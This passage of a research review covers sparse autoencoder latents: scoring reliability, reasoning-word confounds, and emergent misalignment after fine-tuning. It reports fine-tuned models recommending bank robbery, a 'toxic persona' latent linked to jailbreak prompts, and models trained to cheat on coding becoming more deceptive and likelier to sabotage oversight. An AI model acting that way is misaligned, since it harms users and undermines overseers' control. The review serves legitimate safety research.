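The low values for different collections of texts are partly reasonable, since a latent for legal language may look clearer in legal texts than in computer code. That explanation does not apply to random draws from the same collection, yet for simulation and detection, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

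Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, although it had agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. A low ICC can also mean that the latents have similar true scores. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.2 when the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.8 when they have a standard deviation of 0.20.

In both models, these settings together explained more of the variance than the choice among three SAE designs, which explained at most 11%. van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between published scores may reflect the settings rather than the SAEs. This is a fair warning about comparing separate papers, but it applies less to a single study that scores every SAE in the same way, because errors on individual latents largely cancel in an average over hundreds of them. Average detection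 scores for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. Average simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, which is wide enough to hide or create a difference between designs.

Someone who wants to pick out individual latents can average each latent's score over several draws, but averaging over latents does not help. By the standard formula for repeated measurements, it would take about 14 draws for Pythia and 40 for Apertus to raise the ICC for detection to 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. For simulation, the ICC estimates are below zero, so by the formula no number of draws would be enough.

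## Reasoning text and the words that mark it

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before giving an answer. Several research groups have looked for latents that track this reasoning, usually by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't. The two kinds of text also differ in wording, because chains of thought often contain phrases like "wait" and "first, I need to". Researchers can easily mistake a latent that responds only to such phrases for one that tracks reasoning.

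### Contrastive selection

The usual method is contrastive selection. Researchers run the model on a set of reasoning texts and a set of other texts and reduce each latent's activations on each text to one number, often the maximum. They then rank the latents by how much this number differs between the two sets, using Cohen's d or a similar measure.

A latent with an activation of 10 on the word "wait" and zero on everything else has a maximum of 10 in any text that contains the word. If 60% of the reasoning texts and 5% of the others contain it, the average maximums are 6 and 0.5, and Cohen's d is about 1.45. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this method on several models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, and the average d of their top 100 latents was between 0.68 and 1.04. A latent that detects only "wait" would therefore rank near the top.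 Taking the maximum also ignores how long a latent stays active, so one brief spike scores as well as activation of the same height throughout a chain of reasoning.

### Starting from reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, built their search around the words themselves. They compared the chains of thought of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with formal solutions to the same problems, and picked ten words of doubt, reflection or exploration that the chains used much more often. They then scored the 65,536 latents of an SAE on a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B:

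score = (share of activation near the words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

Each share is the latent's average activation divided by the total for all latents. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. H is 1 if the latent is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. A latent with 0.4% of the activation near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.3% if H is 1 and −0.1% if H is 0. A latent that detects only one word therefore scores low, but one that responds to all ten words and nothing else would score very high.

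Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 highest-scoring latents and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with each of the 46 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and chose nine that improved accuracy and one that shortened the answers. In further tests, steering with seven of the ten produced fairly consistent gains and lengthened the chains of thought by up to about 20%. The largest gain was on the AIME 2024 competition, where accuracy rose from 53.3% to 66.7%.

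That gain is only four more correct answers out of 30, and it is the best result among several latents, so luck may explain part of it. The gains on MATH-500 are probably inflated too, because the same problems were used to choose the latents. Longer answers don't show what a latent represents either. Researchers can already lengthen a model's reasoning by inserting the word "wait" where it would have stopped (budget forcing), and a latent that merely makes "wait" more likely could have the same effect.

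A comparison with the ordinary Llama model gives some evidence that the 46 latents are more than word detectors. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on that model and then trained it further with reasoning text, with the reasoning model, or with both. With both, 51 to 60% of the 46 latents had a close match in the new SAE, compared with 4% when only the text changed and none when only the model changed. A simple detector for "wait" should have appeared when only the text changed, because reasoning text is full of that word. However, the SAE that the 46 latents came from was also trained on the reasoning model processing reasoning text, so we should expect more matches under those conditions whatever the latents represent. Repeating the comparison with randomly chosen latents would show how many more matches to expect for this reason.

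### Choosing latents by what they make the model write

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, selected latents by their effect on the output. They wanted to control five strategies, including backtracking and checking an answer by a different method. For each strategy, they kept latents whose decoder directions strongly promoted at least two of its keywords. They then steered the model with each remaining latent, and GPT-4o judged whether the strategy was clearer than in unsteered text.

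About 61% of the latents that passed the keyword step could control a strategy in one model and 52% could in another, compared with 33% and 27% of the latents chosen by Galichin and colleagues' score. A latent's activity around reasoning words is therefore a poor guide to how it affects the model's reasoning.

Fang and colleagues produced the intended strategy on new AIME problems 76% of the time by steering with the best latents, compared with 41% by raising the scores of the keywords directly. In one example, raising the keywords' scores made the model write "another" but keep testing values, whereas steering made it look for a different approach. They conclude that the latents encode strategies and not just keywords.

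This comparison is less decisive because the SAE was at the model's last layer. If the steering changes that layer's output, only a rescaling and the unembedding matrix remain before the token scores, so steering shifts each token's score by a roughly fixed amount. The result may show only that adjusting the scores of the whole vocabulary works better than adjusting those of a few keywords. Fang and colleagues also found good control from about layer 20 onwards in one model. Repeating the keyword comparison around layer 20 would be more informative, because later layers could process the change before the model chose a word.

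### Same problems, different text

Comparing two versions of the same problem removes differences in subject matter. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave two small models school maths problems with and without three worked examples in the prompt. They ranked latents by the difference in activation between the two versions at the end of the prompt, then copied the activations of the top latents from the run with examples into the run without them.

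This made the correct answer more likely in the larger model, Pythia-2.8B, but had no reliable benefit in Pythia-70M. Even in the larger model, copying randomly chosen latents often worked better than copying the top-ranked ones. The ranking therefore missed much of the useful information, which Chen and colleagues suggest is spread over many moderately active latents. They trained separate SAEs for the two kinds of prompt, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the copying used one SAE or both. If it used both, latent 5 in one would be unrelated to latent 5 in the other, because each SAE numbers its latents arbitrarily.

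In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write each solution twice, once in words and once in symbols. They averaged each latent's activation over each version and ranked latents by the absolute difference. Latents for commas and other punctuation were about equally active in both versions, so they mostly ranked low.

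A latent that tracked the reasoning itself would also be active in both versions and would cancel out. The remaining latents, such as one for "numeric expressions and mathematical components", distinguish prose from formulas. Steering with the selected latents still raised accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by at most 4.8 percentage points. But Li and colleagues seem to have tuned the steering partly on the questions they report results on, and a version without an SAE gave similar gains on the one model they tested with both methods.

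### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues tested whether wording alone could explain contrastively selected latents. They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The latent must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning. It must keep firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style without changing its logic.

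Their reasoning texts came from two collections of chains of thought, one on difficult maths and one on general questions, and the other texts came from the web. They cut every text to 64 tokens, computed each latent's maximum activation and took the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d. They did this for 22 configurations, which varied in model, layer, reasoning collection and ranking measure.

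For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted three of them into web texts, at the start, spread through the text or in place of other words. They also tried two-token and three-token sequences. The strongest effect among eight ways of inserting tokens decided the candidate's category. Adding up the 14 main configurations gives these totals:

| Rise in activation after insertion | Cohen's d | Share of 1,400 candidates |
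|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues count the top three rows as sensitive to tokens, which covers 45% to 90% of candidates in each main configuration. Including the other eight configurations widens the range to 43% to 96%. The small effects are weak evidence of sensitivity, because two normal distributions separated by a d of 0.2 overlap by 92%. Wording is a good explanation for the 44% of candidates with large effects and a plausible one for many of the 12% with medium effects. The results also vary by model, and in Gemma-2-2B only 1 or 2% of candidates showed a large effect.

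For one configuration, Ma and colleagues report that inserting the tokens raised the candidates' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they measured on reasoning text. A few very active latents could dominate this average. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so for a typical candidate the inserted tokens reproduced only part of the difference.

They compared each altered text with ordinary web text, not with text that had three random tokens inserted. In the same configuration, putting tokens at the start worked best for 70% of candidates. An odd beginning might activate some latents whatever the tokens are, and a random-token control would reveal this.

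### Counterexamples and paraphrases

The remaining latents needed a more flexible test, so Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each main configuration, 248 in all, and gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro examples of what activated each one. Gemini proposed an explanation for each latent, then tried to write two kinds of counterexample to its link with reasoning: texts without reasoning that should activate the latent, and paraphrased reasoning texts that should not.

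A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the latent exceeded half of its maximum activation on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the latent stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop after three successes of each kind.

None of the 248 latents met the criteria. One latent responded to the phrase "First, I need to" and fired just as readily when the sentence went on to describe coring an apple. The insertion test had missed this latent, probably because the phrase is longer than the sequences Ma and colleagues inserted. Another latent fired on first-person reasoning about sharing 17 sweets between two children, but not on a paraphrase that included "17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind".

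With 50 attempts on each side, even a good latent could fail. If a latent were wrong on a random 10% of texts, Gemini would find at least three errors of each kind about 79% of the time. But in Ma and colleagues' summary of 153 latents, three quarters failed within two rounds. A latent with 10% random errors would fail that quickly less than 1% of the time. Well-chosen wording can therefore easily cause errors in these latents, but the test doesn't measure how often they are wrong on ordinary text.

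Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One supposedly non-reasoning text begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated" and works out what to check. Many people would call that practical reasoning, and a latent for planning should fire on it. Some paraphrases change more than the style. One turns a plan for answering a question about multilingual software into a flat statement that translation alone isn't enough, and a latent that tracks planning would be correct not to fire on it. Human raters who didn't know how the latents had responded could check which texts contain reasoning, much as raters checked the imitation texts in Tian and colleagues' study of latent sensitivity.

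Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top candidates from the maths collection. They describe the effect as minimal changes or lower accuracy, but two of the latents cut accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6% and 20.2%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably disrupted the model's writing in general. Only three latents were tested, each at a single strength, so the results are weak evidence about how steering with the others would affect the model.

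### Why sparsity favours a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect latents that respond to cues. In their model, the activity for a reasoning text has two parts. A stable cue, such as the presence of "wait", has strength a and always points in the same direction. The rest varies from text to text, spread at random over n other directions, with a typical overall strength of b. The SAE has a perfect dictionary, with one unit for each direction, and its activations minimise the squared error plus λ times the total activation.

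The best solution moves every activation towards zero by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, λ/2 is 0.25, so the cue falls from 1 to 0.75. If the varying part is spread over 16 directions, its typical size in each is 1/√16 = 0.25, and about two thirds of these activations become zero. With 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1 and about 99% become zero.

The theorem limits how much of the varying part's energy, meaning its sum of squares, can survive on average:

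share of energy kept ≤ 2φ(u) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The limit is 48% for 16 directions (u = 1) and 1.4% for 100 directions (u = 2.5). The exact formula in the proof gives lower values, about 15% and 0.24%. The cue keeps 56% of its energy in both cases. This loss comes from spreading the variation thinly across the directions, and for a given λ and b it grows with the number of directions. It differs from absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one.

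The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the SAE would keep it as easily as the cue. The argument also assumes that the variation is spread over all 100 directions at once, which is the worst case for a sparse code. If each text instead used only four of the directions, each with a strength of 0.5, the total energy would still be 1, but each activation would keep 0.25 and 25% of the energy would survive. Individual latents for backtracking or for splitting a problem into cases are therefore possible if each text uses only a few such steps. The theorem explains how an SAE could lose reasoning and keep the cue, but whether this happens depends on how the language model represents reasoning, which the theorem doesn't cover.

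### When the cue is part of the reasoning

A word like "wait" often marks the point where a model abandons one approach and tries another, so a latent for changing course should probably respond when someone inserts "wait" into a text. Sensitivity to a cue therefore doesn't prove that a latent represents only that cue. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out latents that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning.

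Their criteria also require a single latent to track reasoning of every kind and style. As in the bird photograph example, a small group of latents can match an attribute that no single latent covers. If one latent tracks arithmetic and another tracks planning, each will fail the paraphrase test on some texts, though the two together might pass. The random sets that worked well for Chen and colleagues also support this possibility.

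The choice of texts may also matter. Chains of thought about maths differ from web pages in subject, format and point of view, so many of the top 100 latents were unlikely to be about reasoning. A latent for reasoning in general should appear in the top 100 for both reasoning collections, but only 11 to 32 did, depending on the model and layer. A passage of 64 tokens is also too short to show much of an argument. The study is good evidence that passing this kind of contrast is not enough to call a latent a reasoning feature, but much weaker evidence that SAEs contain no information about reasoning.

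### Separating the words from the reasoning

A better contrast would hold the wording constant. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) does this for grammatical number. Each set of inputs uses the same two nouns joined by "near", and only their number changes, as in "the key near the cabinets" and "the keys near the cabinets". The researchers used some nouns to choose a group of twelve latents, then tested the group on word forms they hadn't used to choose it, so a group that responded only to particular words would fail.

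Reasoning is harder to change without changing the words. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward pieces of reasoning with 1,000 low-reward ones. All of them have the same format, so latents for general chain-of-thought style should mostly cancel out. As the title indicates, the completeness of the solution is still a confound, because a latent that responds to a finished answer could separate the two sets without tracking the quality of the reasoning.

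Another option is to vary the phrases and the reasoning independently, with four kinds of text: reasoning with and without the typical phrases, and other text with and without them. Suppose one latent responds only to the phrases, with an average activation of 8 when they are present and 1 when they aren't. Another responds only to reasoning, with the same two averages. Ordinary contrastive selection can't distinguish these latents, because it compares reasoning that has the phrases with other text that lacks them, and both latents average 8 against 1. On reasoning without the phrases, the latent that responds to phrases averages 1, while the one that responds to reasoning still averages 8.

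Gemini's counterexamples and paraphrases are attempts at the two missing kinds of text, but Gemini generated them to make particular latents fail. A fixed collection, written without reference to any latent and checked by people, would show how often each latent fails. Researchers could also test groups of latents by fitting a probe to several of them on part of the collection, then testing the probe on texts with different phrases.

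## Misaligned answers after fine-tuning

Contrastive selection compares two sets of text, so differences in wording can distort the results. Researchers can avoid this by giving the same text to two versions of a language model that differ only in their training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow field starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

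Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset. When they fine-tuned on the same kind of code presented as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself.

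Wang and colleagues found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a request for ten ways to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o began its list with freelance work, while a version fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice began with robbing a bank.

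### How a grader turns answers into a score

Wang and colleagues put 44 open-ended questions to each model and had GPT-4o grade the answers. GPT-4o first set aside refusals and answers that were incoherent, off-topic or obviously absurd, and the researchers sampled new answers to replace them. GPT-4o then rated the remaining answers from 1 to 5 for how evil they were. Endorsing theft counted as evil, but wishing for money when asked about wishes did not. The misalignment score was the share of answers rated 4 or 5.

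Replacing answers can change the score a lot. If 30 of 100 answers to a question are evil, 20 are ordinary and 50 are absurd, the score is 60% instead of 30%. To exclude such cases, the researchers limit how incoherent a model may be. In steering experiments, however, the 10% limit seems to cover only garbled and off-topic answers, so a model that gave mostly absurd answers could still get a high score from the rest.

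Ten of the 44 questions are about health, so part of the score for a model trained on bad health advice comes from questions on the topic it was trained on. This probably matters little, because the models trained on bad car advice scored about as high (56 to 62%, against 60% for bad health advice).

In other studies, a judge model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and about 50 or higher for coherence. Nadaf found that one such judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. The rate also depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with the same overall rate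 can misbehave in different ways, and that a loss of ability can look like misalignment. Rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The SAE has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on each token. Wang and colleagues trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of the kind of text the base model had learned from. They then applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and calculated for each latent:

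change = average activation in the fine-tuned model − average activation in the original model

Both averages cover the same 44 prompts and leave out the system message (the fixed instructions at the start of a conversation). The researchers averaged the change over nine misaligned models, one for insecure code and one for each field of advice, and numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 has the tenth-largest increase.

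Both models receive the same text, so the activation of a latent that responds only to a word like "wait" should barely differ between them unless fine-tuning altered how the model processes that word.

The 1,000 latents with the largest increases went on to the next step, in which Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each one at a fixed strength. They took the latents that produced the most misalignment, adjusted the strength for each to keep incoherence at or below 10%, and ended up with ten. The five strongest were:

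| Latent | Description based on top examples | Misalignment score of steered GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | 57% |
| #89 | Sarcastic bad advice | 43% |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech | 38% |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 23% |
| #340 | Sarcastic descriptions of what not to do | 15% |

Steering GPT-4o with each of the other five latents produced misaligned answers 6 to 9% of the time, compared with 0% without steering. The rate was 20% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 56 to 71% after fine-tuning on bad advice in four fields.

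None of the nine latents that increased more than #10 made the final list. The size of the change is useful for narrowing 2.1 million latents to 1,000, but it is a poor guide to which of those affect behaviour.

Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Doing this with latent #10 almost eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model but left some in the model trained on bad legal advice.

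The ranking uses prompts known to bring out the misbehaviour, which someone checking a new model may not have. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents on prompts from the fine-tuning data instead, latent #10 and the three main sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests why, since it found that fine-tuning shifts a model's activity in similar directions on training and evaluation prompts. The steering step would still need a way to measure the behaviour.

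### The "toxic persona" latent

To interpret latent #10, Wang and colleagues looked at the texts that activated it most. In web text, these were mostly quotes from morally questionable people, such as German wartime pilots joking about shooting at crowds. In conversations with chatbots, they were often jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Many of these asked the model to play a character without rules. Steering with the latent made GPT-4o write like a comically evil character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent.

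Some evidence for this interpretation doesn't depend on the SAE. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for giving bad answers, the model sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it was playing a "bad boy persona".

Another experiment helps explain why training on bad car advice would increase the latent's activation. Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable. Wang and colleagues found that steering the original model with latent #10 made the incorrect answers more probable in every advice dataset and the correct answers less probable in almost every one. Training can therefore fit the bad advice by increasing the latent's activation, and the harmful answers on other subjects could be a side effect.

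Latent #10 also separated the models perfectly, because its activation increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, even when the researchers measured it on a single prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had searched through 2.1 million latents. Nine of the 26 fine-tuning datasets had correct answers. With one model per dataset and the increases in random order, the nine aligned models would have the nine smallest increases about once in 3.1 million tries, so one of the latents could quite easily pass this test by luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation for latent #10, though, because it also has a strong effect on behaviour.

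The bigger problem is that all the misaligned models had trained on wrong answers and all the aligned ones on right answers. The latent could be tracking either difference. In three other experiments, the latent and the misalignment score came apart:

- **Mixed data.** The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.
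- **Cheating on coding tasks.** Versions of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating also scored 0%, but the latent's activation rose. These models did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.
- **Human-written data.** Some models trained on answers written by people gave misaligned answers without much change in the latent. Most of these models were also somewhat incoherent.

Wang and colleagues propose using the latent as an early warning. Results from the cheating models support this, because the latent revealed a problem that the main score missed. For the models with 5% bad data, it's harder to tell an early warning from a false alarm. A fair test would be to fix a threshold in advance and apply it to new models trained on other kinds of data.

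Further training on good data removed most of the misalignment. Misalignment in the insecure-code model fell from 17.7% to 0.1% after 35 training steps on secure code, or roughly 120 examples. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. But latent #10 did not return to its original level after the health advice, and that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another field seems to suppress the broad misalignment without fully undoing the narrow training.

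### What else fine-tuning changes

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so some latents may become more active whether the training data are good or bad. Arditi and Chen (2025) found this in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, which repeated part of the work on two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each on bad medical advice and picked out ten latents per model that seemed relevant to misalignment, including ones for manipulation and jailbreaks. These latents also became more active after training on good medical advice, and the increase was smaller but still surprisingly large.

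*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) ranks latents by the difference in average activation between a model trained on bad advice and one trained on good advice in the same field. This cancels the effects of the topic and of fine-tuning in general. For example, if a latent's average activation is 0.10 in the original model, 0.40 after training on bad advice and 0.35 after training on good advice, only 0.05 of the 0.30 rise after bad advice is specific to bad advice.

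The researchers tested four open models in three fields. Misalignment rates were 17 to 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice and at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice. Even with the better comparison, most of the 200 latents whose activation increased the most had no obvious connection to alignment. Many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a prompt. The researchers read the latents' descriptions and picked about 30 candidates per model. Steering with a fifth of these candidates caused misalignment. The strongest, a latent for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, produced a misalignment rate of 62%.

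A latent's rank by change was unrelated to its effect in steering, but the descriptions helped identify latents that produced misaligned answers. In three of the models, steering with latents chosen by description produced an average misalignment rate of 2 to 5%, compared with 0.2% or less for latents drawn at random from the same top 200. Steering alone therefore doesn't explain the misalignment.

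Three of the four effective latents in Llama were among those that Arditi and Chen had picked out by a different method. Arditi and Chen also fine-tuned Llama with three random seeds and found that 145 of the top 200 latents were the same in all three runs. The result is therefore stable across selection methods and fine-tuning runs, but both studies used the same SAE, and a different one might divide the same activity differently.

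A model trained on good advice is an imperfect control for style. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks about nosebleeds after using a sauna. The correct answer is cautious and recommends a doctor, while the incorrect ones are breezy and say a doctor is usually unnecessary. A latent for cautious advice would activate differently in the two fine-tuned models even if it were unrelated to evil answers to other questions.

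### Latents that become less active

Changes in tone may partly explain emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The latent with the largest drop, #-1, activates on clear explanatory web text and most strongly at the start of the assistant's answer in a conversation. Many of the other latents that affected misalignment relate to giving answers or advice.

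Steering with latent #-1 brought every misaligned model below 1% misalignment and below 1% incoherence. No other latent worked as well. Suppressing the latents that restored good behaviour often caused little misalignment in the original model, so losing the usual assistant manner seems to contribute to misalignment without being enough to cause it. A search limited to latents that increased after fine-tuning would have missed the ones that decreased.

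### When the label is narrower than the effect

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents whose activation changes most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They instead estimated how much each latent contributed to an answer:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, a is the activity vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the rate at which the answer's loss changes with the activity. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable. If moving one unit along d lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activity is 3 units above average in that direction, the attribution is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A latent that lowers the loss by 1 per unit but is only 0.1 units above average has an attribution of 0.1.

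For a model trained on bad health advice, they calculated this for 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and ranked latents by the difference. The top 100 latents in this ranking included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 ranked by change in activation. This ranking also requires only one model, so it can be used when there is no earlier version to compare it with.

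Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the procedure on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53 percentage points in one case and undesirable validation by 40 in the other. The texts that activated it most were long political arguments, and a researcher who labelled it "political commentary" from those examples would not have expected either effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it "provocative" after also examining the tokens it promotes and the text generated when steering with it.

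The name "toxic persona" has a similar weakness. Steering GPT-4o with latent #10 makes it recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate, whereas steering with the satire latent #31 reduces its accuracy. Steering with latent #10 can match the overall score of a model trained on bad advice without reproducing everything that changed in that model.

### Features that the original SAE may lack

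An SAE trained before fine-tuning can represent new activity only with its existing latents. If fine-tuning creates a new feature, the SAE may spread it over several latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues expected few new features after such brief training and suggested that studying the effects of longer training may require other tools.

The SAE's training data can also matter. Arditi and Chen trained SAEs on different kinds of text, and the one trained only on pre-training text seemed to reveal fewer latents relevant to misalignment than those also trained on conversations. Wang and colleagues used only pre-training text and still found clear persona latents, perhaps because their SAE was 16 times as large and trained on far more tokens.

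In both open models, setting the ten chosen latents to zero reduced misalignment significantly but did not eliminate it. Other latents, other layers or activity that the SAE doesn't capture could account for the rest.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) fits one set of latents to the original and fine-tuned models together, so it can include features that appear only after fine-tuning. Yet its main latent for emergent misalignment also caused misaligned answers in the original model. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues also found that directions for personality traits, including an "evil" one, stayed very similar after misaligned fine-tuning. So when fine-tuning is short, the important directions mostly seem to exist beforehand.

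### Finding the persona without an SAE

Nadaf looked for such directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning, using ordinary activity vectors. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after instructions that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activity came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four fields and kept the four main directions of difference in each.

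These sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average between fields, where 1 means the sets are identical and random sets would overlap by about 0.0008. Nadaf built matching sets for style and topic to test whether either could explain the result. The persona directions shared across fields overlapped by only 0.18 with those for style and 0.10 with those for topic. This test addresses the style confound more directly than a comparison with a model trained on good advice can.

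Removing the persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have had nothing to generalise to other subjects. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misalignment.

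Nadaf's own fine-tuning on code also did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found. Misalignment was 1.8 to 5.2% after insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version. The effect of apparent intent may depend on the model.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also works without an SAE. It traces the difference in activity between aligned and misaligned answers to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Three of the five most important heads were the same in every fine-tuned model, which suggests that different bad datasets act through partly shared mechanisms.

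Both methods require the researcher to choose the contrast, such as reckless versus cautious. An SAE can suggest something nobody thought to look for, as the sarcasm latents show. Wang and colleagues also say it helped them progress faster than simpler methods did.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* questions whether these models adopt a persona. It reports that models trained on insecure code gave ratings bunched near the top of the scale, unlike original models told to play toxic characters. On this account, fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent distinct characters instead of switching it to a bad one. The steering results don't rule this out, since steering a latent can produce villainous answers in an undamaged model even if that latent isn't the main thing fine-tuning changed. Comparing latent activations in a misaligned model with those in the original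 model playing a villain would help decide between the two accounts.

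## Fact recall and neutrino events: testing latents by intervention

In OpenAI's persona study, the latents whose activation changed most were often not the ones that changed the model's behaviour when steered. The same mismatch can arise whenever researchers find latents by association and then intervene on them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) measured it on tasks with a known answer, such as naming a country's language, giving an antonym or subtracting two-digit numbers.

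### The first latent and the twenty-third

Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". For this kind of question, Guo and colleagues selected 39 latents using FDFI, which measures how strongly each latent is associated with the answer's probability while accounting for correlations between latents. Ablating the top-ranked latent, number 102779, raised the probability of "Turkish" only to 0.353. Ablating number 99439, which ranked 23rd, raised it to 0.403. Ablating 102779 changed the model's activity four times as much as ablating 99439, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference.

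Both ablations raised the probability, so latent 99439 had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Its effect was smaller on two other prompts, where the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon rose from 0.448 to 0.462 and that of "Italian" for Italy rose from 0.622 to 0.629. The top-ranked latent had almost no effect on either.

Guo and colleagues chose this example using a rule that accepted only cases where their own selection method outperformed FDFI, and only one case qualified. The example illustrates what can go wrong, but only their larger experiments can show how often this happens.

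### Two functions that fit the same data

Guo and colleagues proved that association generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention, whichever statistic a researcher uses. An intervention can move the activity in a direction in which it never varies across the observed inputs, and the data then contain no information about the effect.

Suppose three prompts produce the activity vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the model's outputs are 1, 2 and 3. The output could be the first entry, or it could equally be the first entry plus ten times the second, because the second is always zero. Every correlation, group difference and probe weight is the same under both functions.

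Now the researcher steers with a latent whose decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), which the SAE learned from other text. Under the first function, the output rises by 0.6. Under the second, it rises by 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.6. A third function, the first entry minus ten times the second, also fits the data, and under it the output falls by 7.4. The data therefore don't determine the size or sign of the effect.

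The real experiments came close to this situation. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. The activity of Gemma-2-9B on a ten-token prompt has more than 30,000 entries, but eleven prompts can vary in at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions.

More prompts would cover more directions. The proof also allows the unknown function to differ from the real model by any linear term, and trained networks are probably less arbitrary than that. Association could still be a useful guide in practice, but experiments have to establish this.

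### One gradient for every latent

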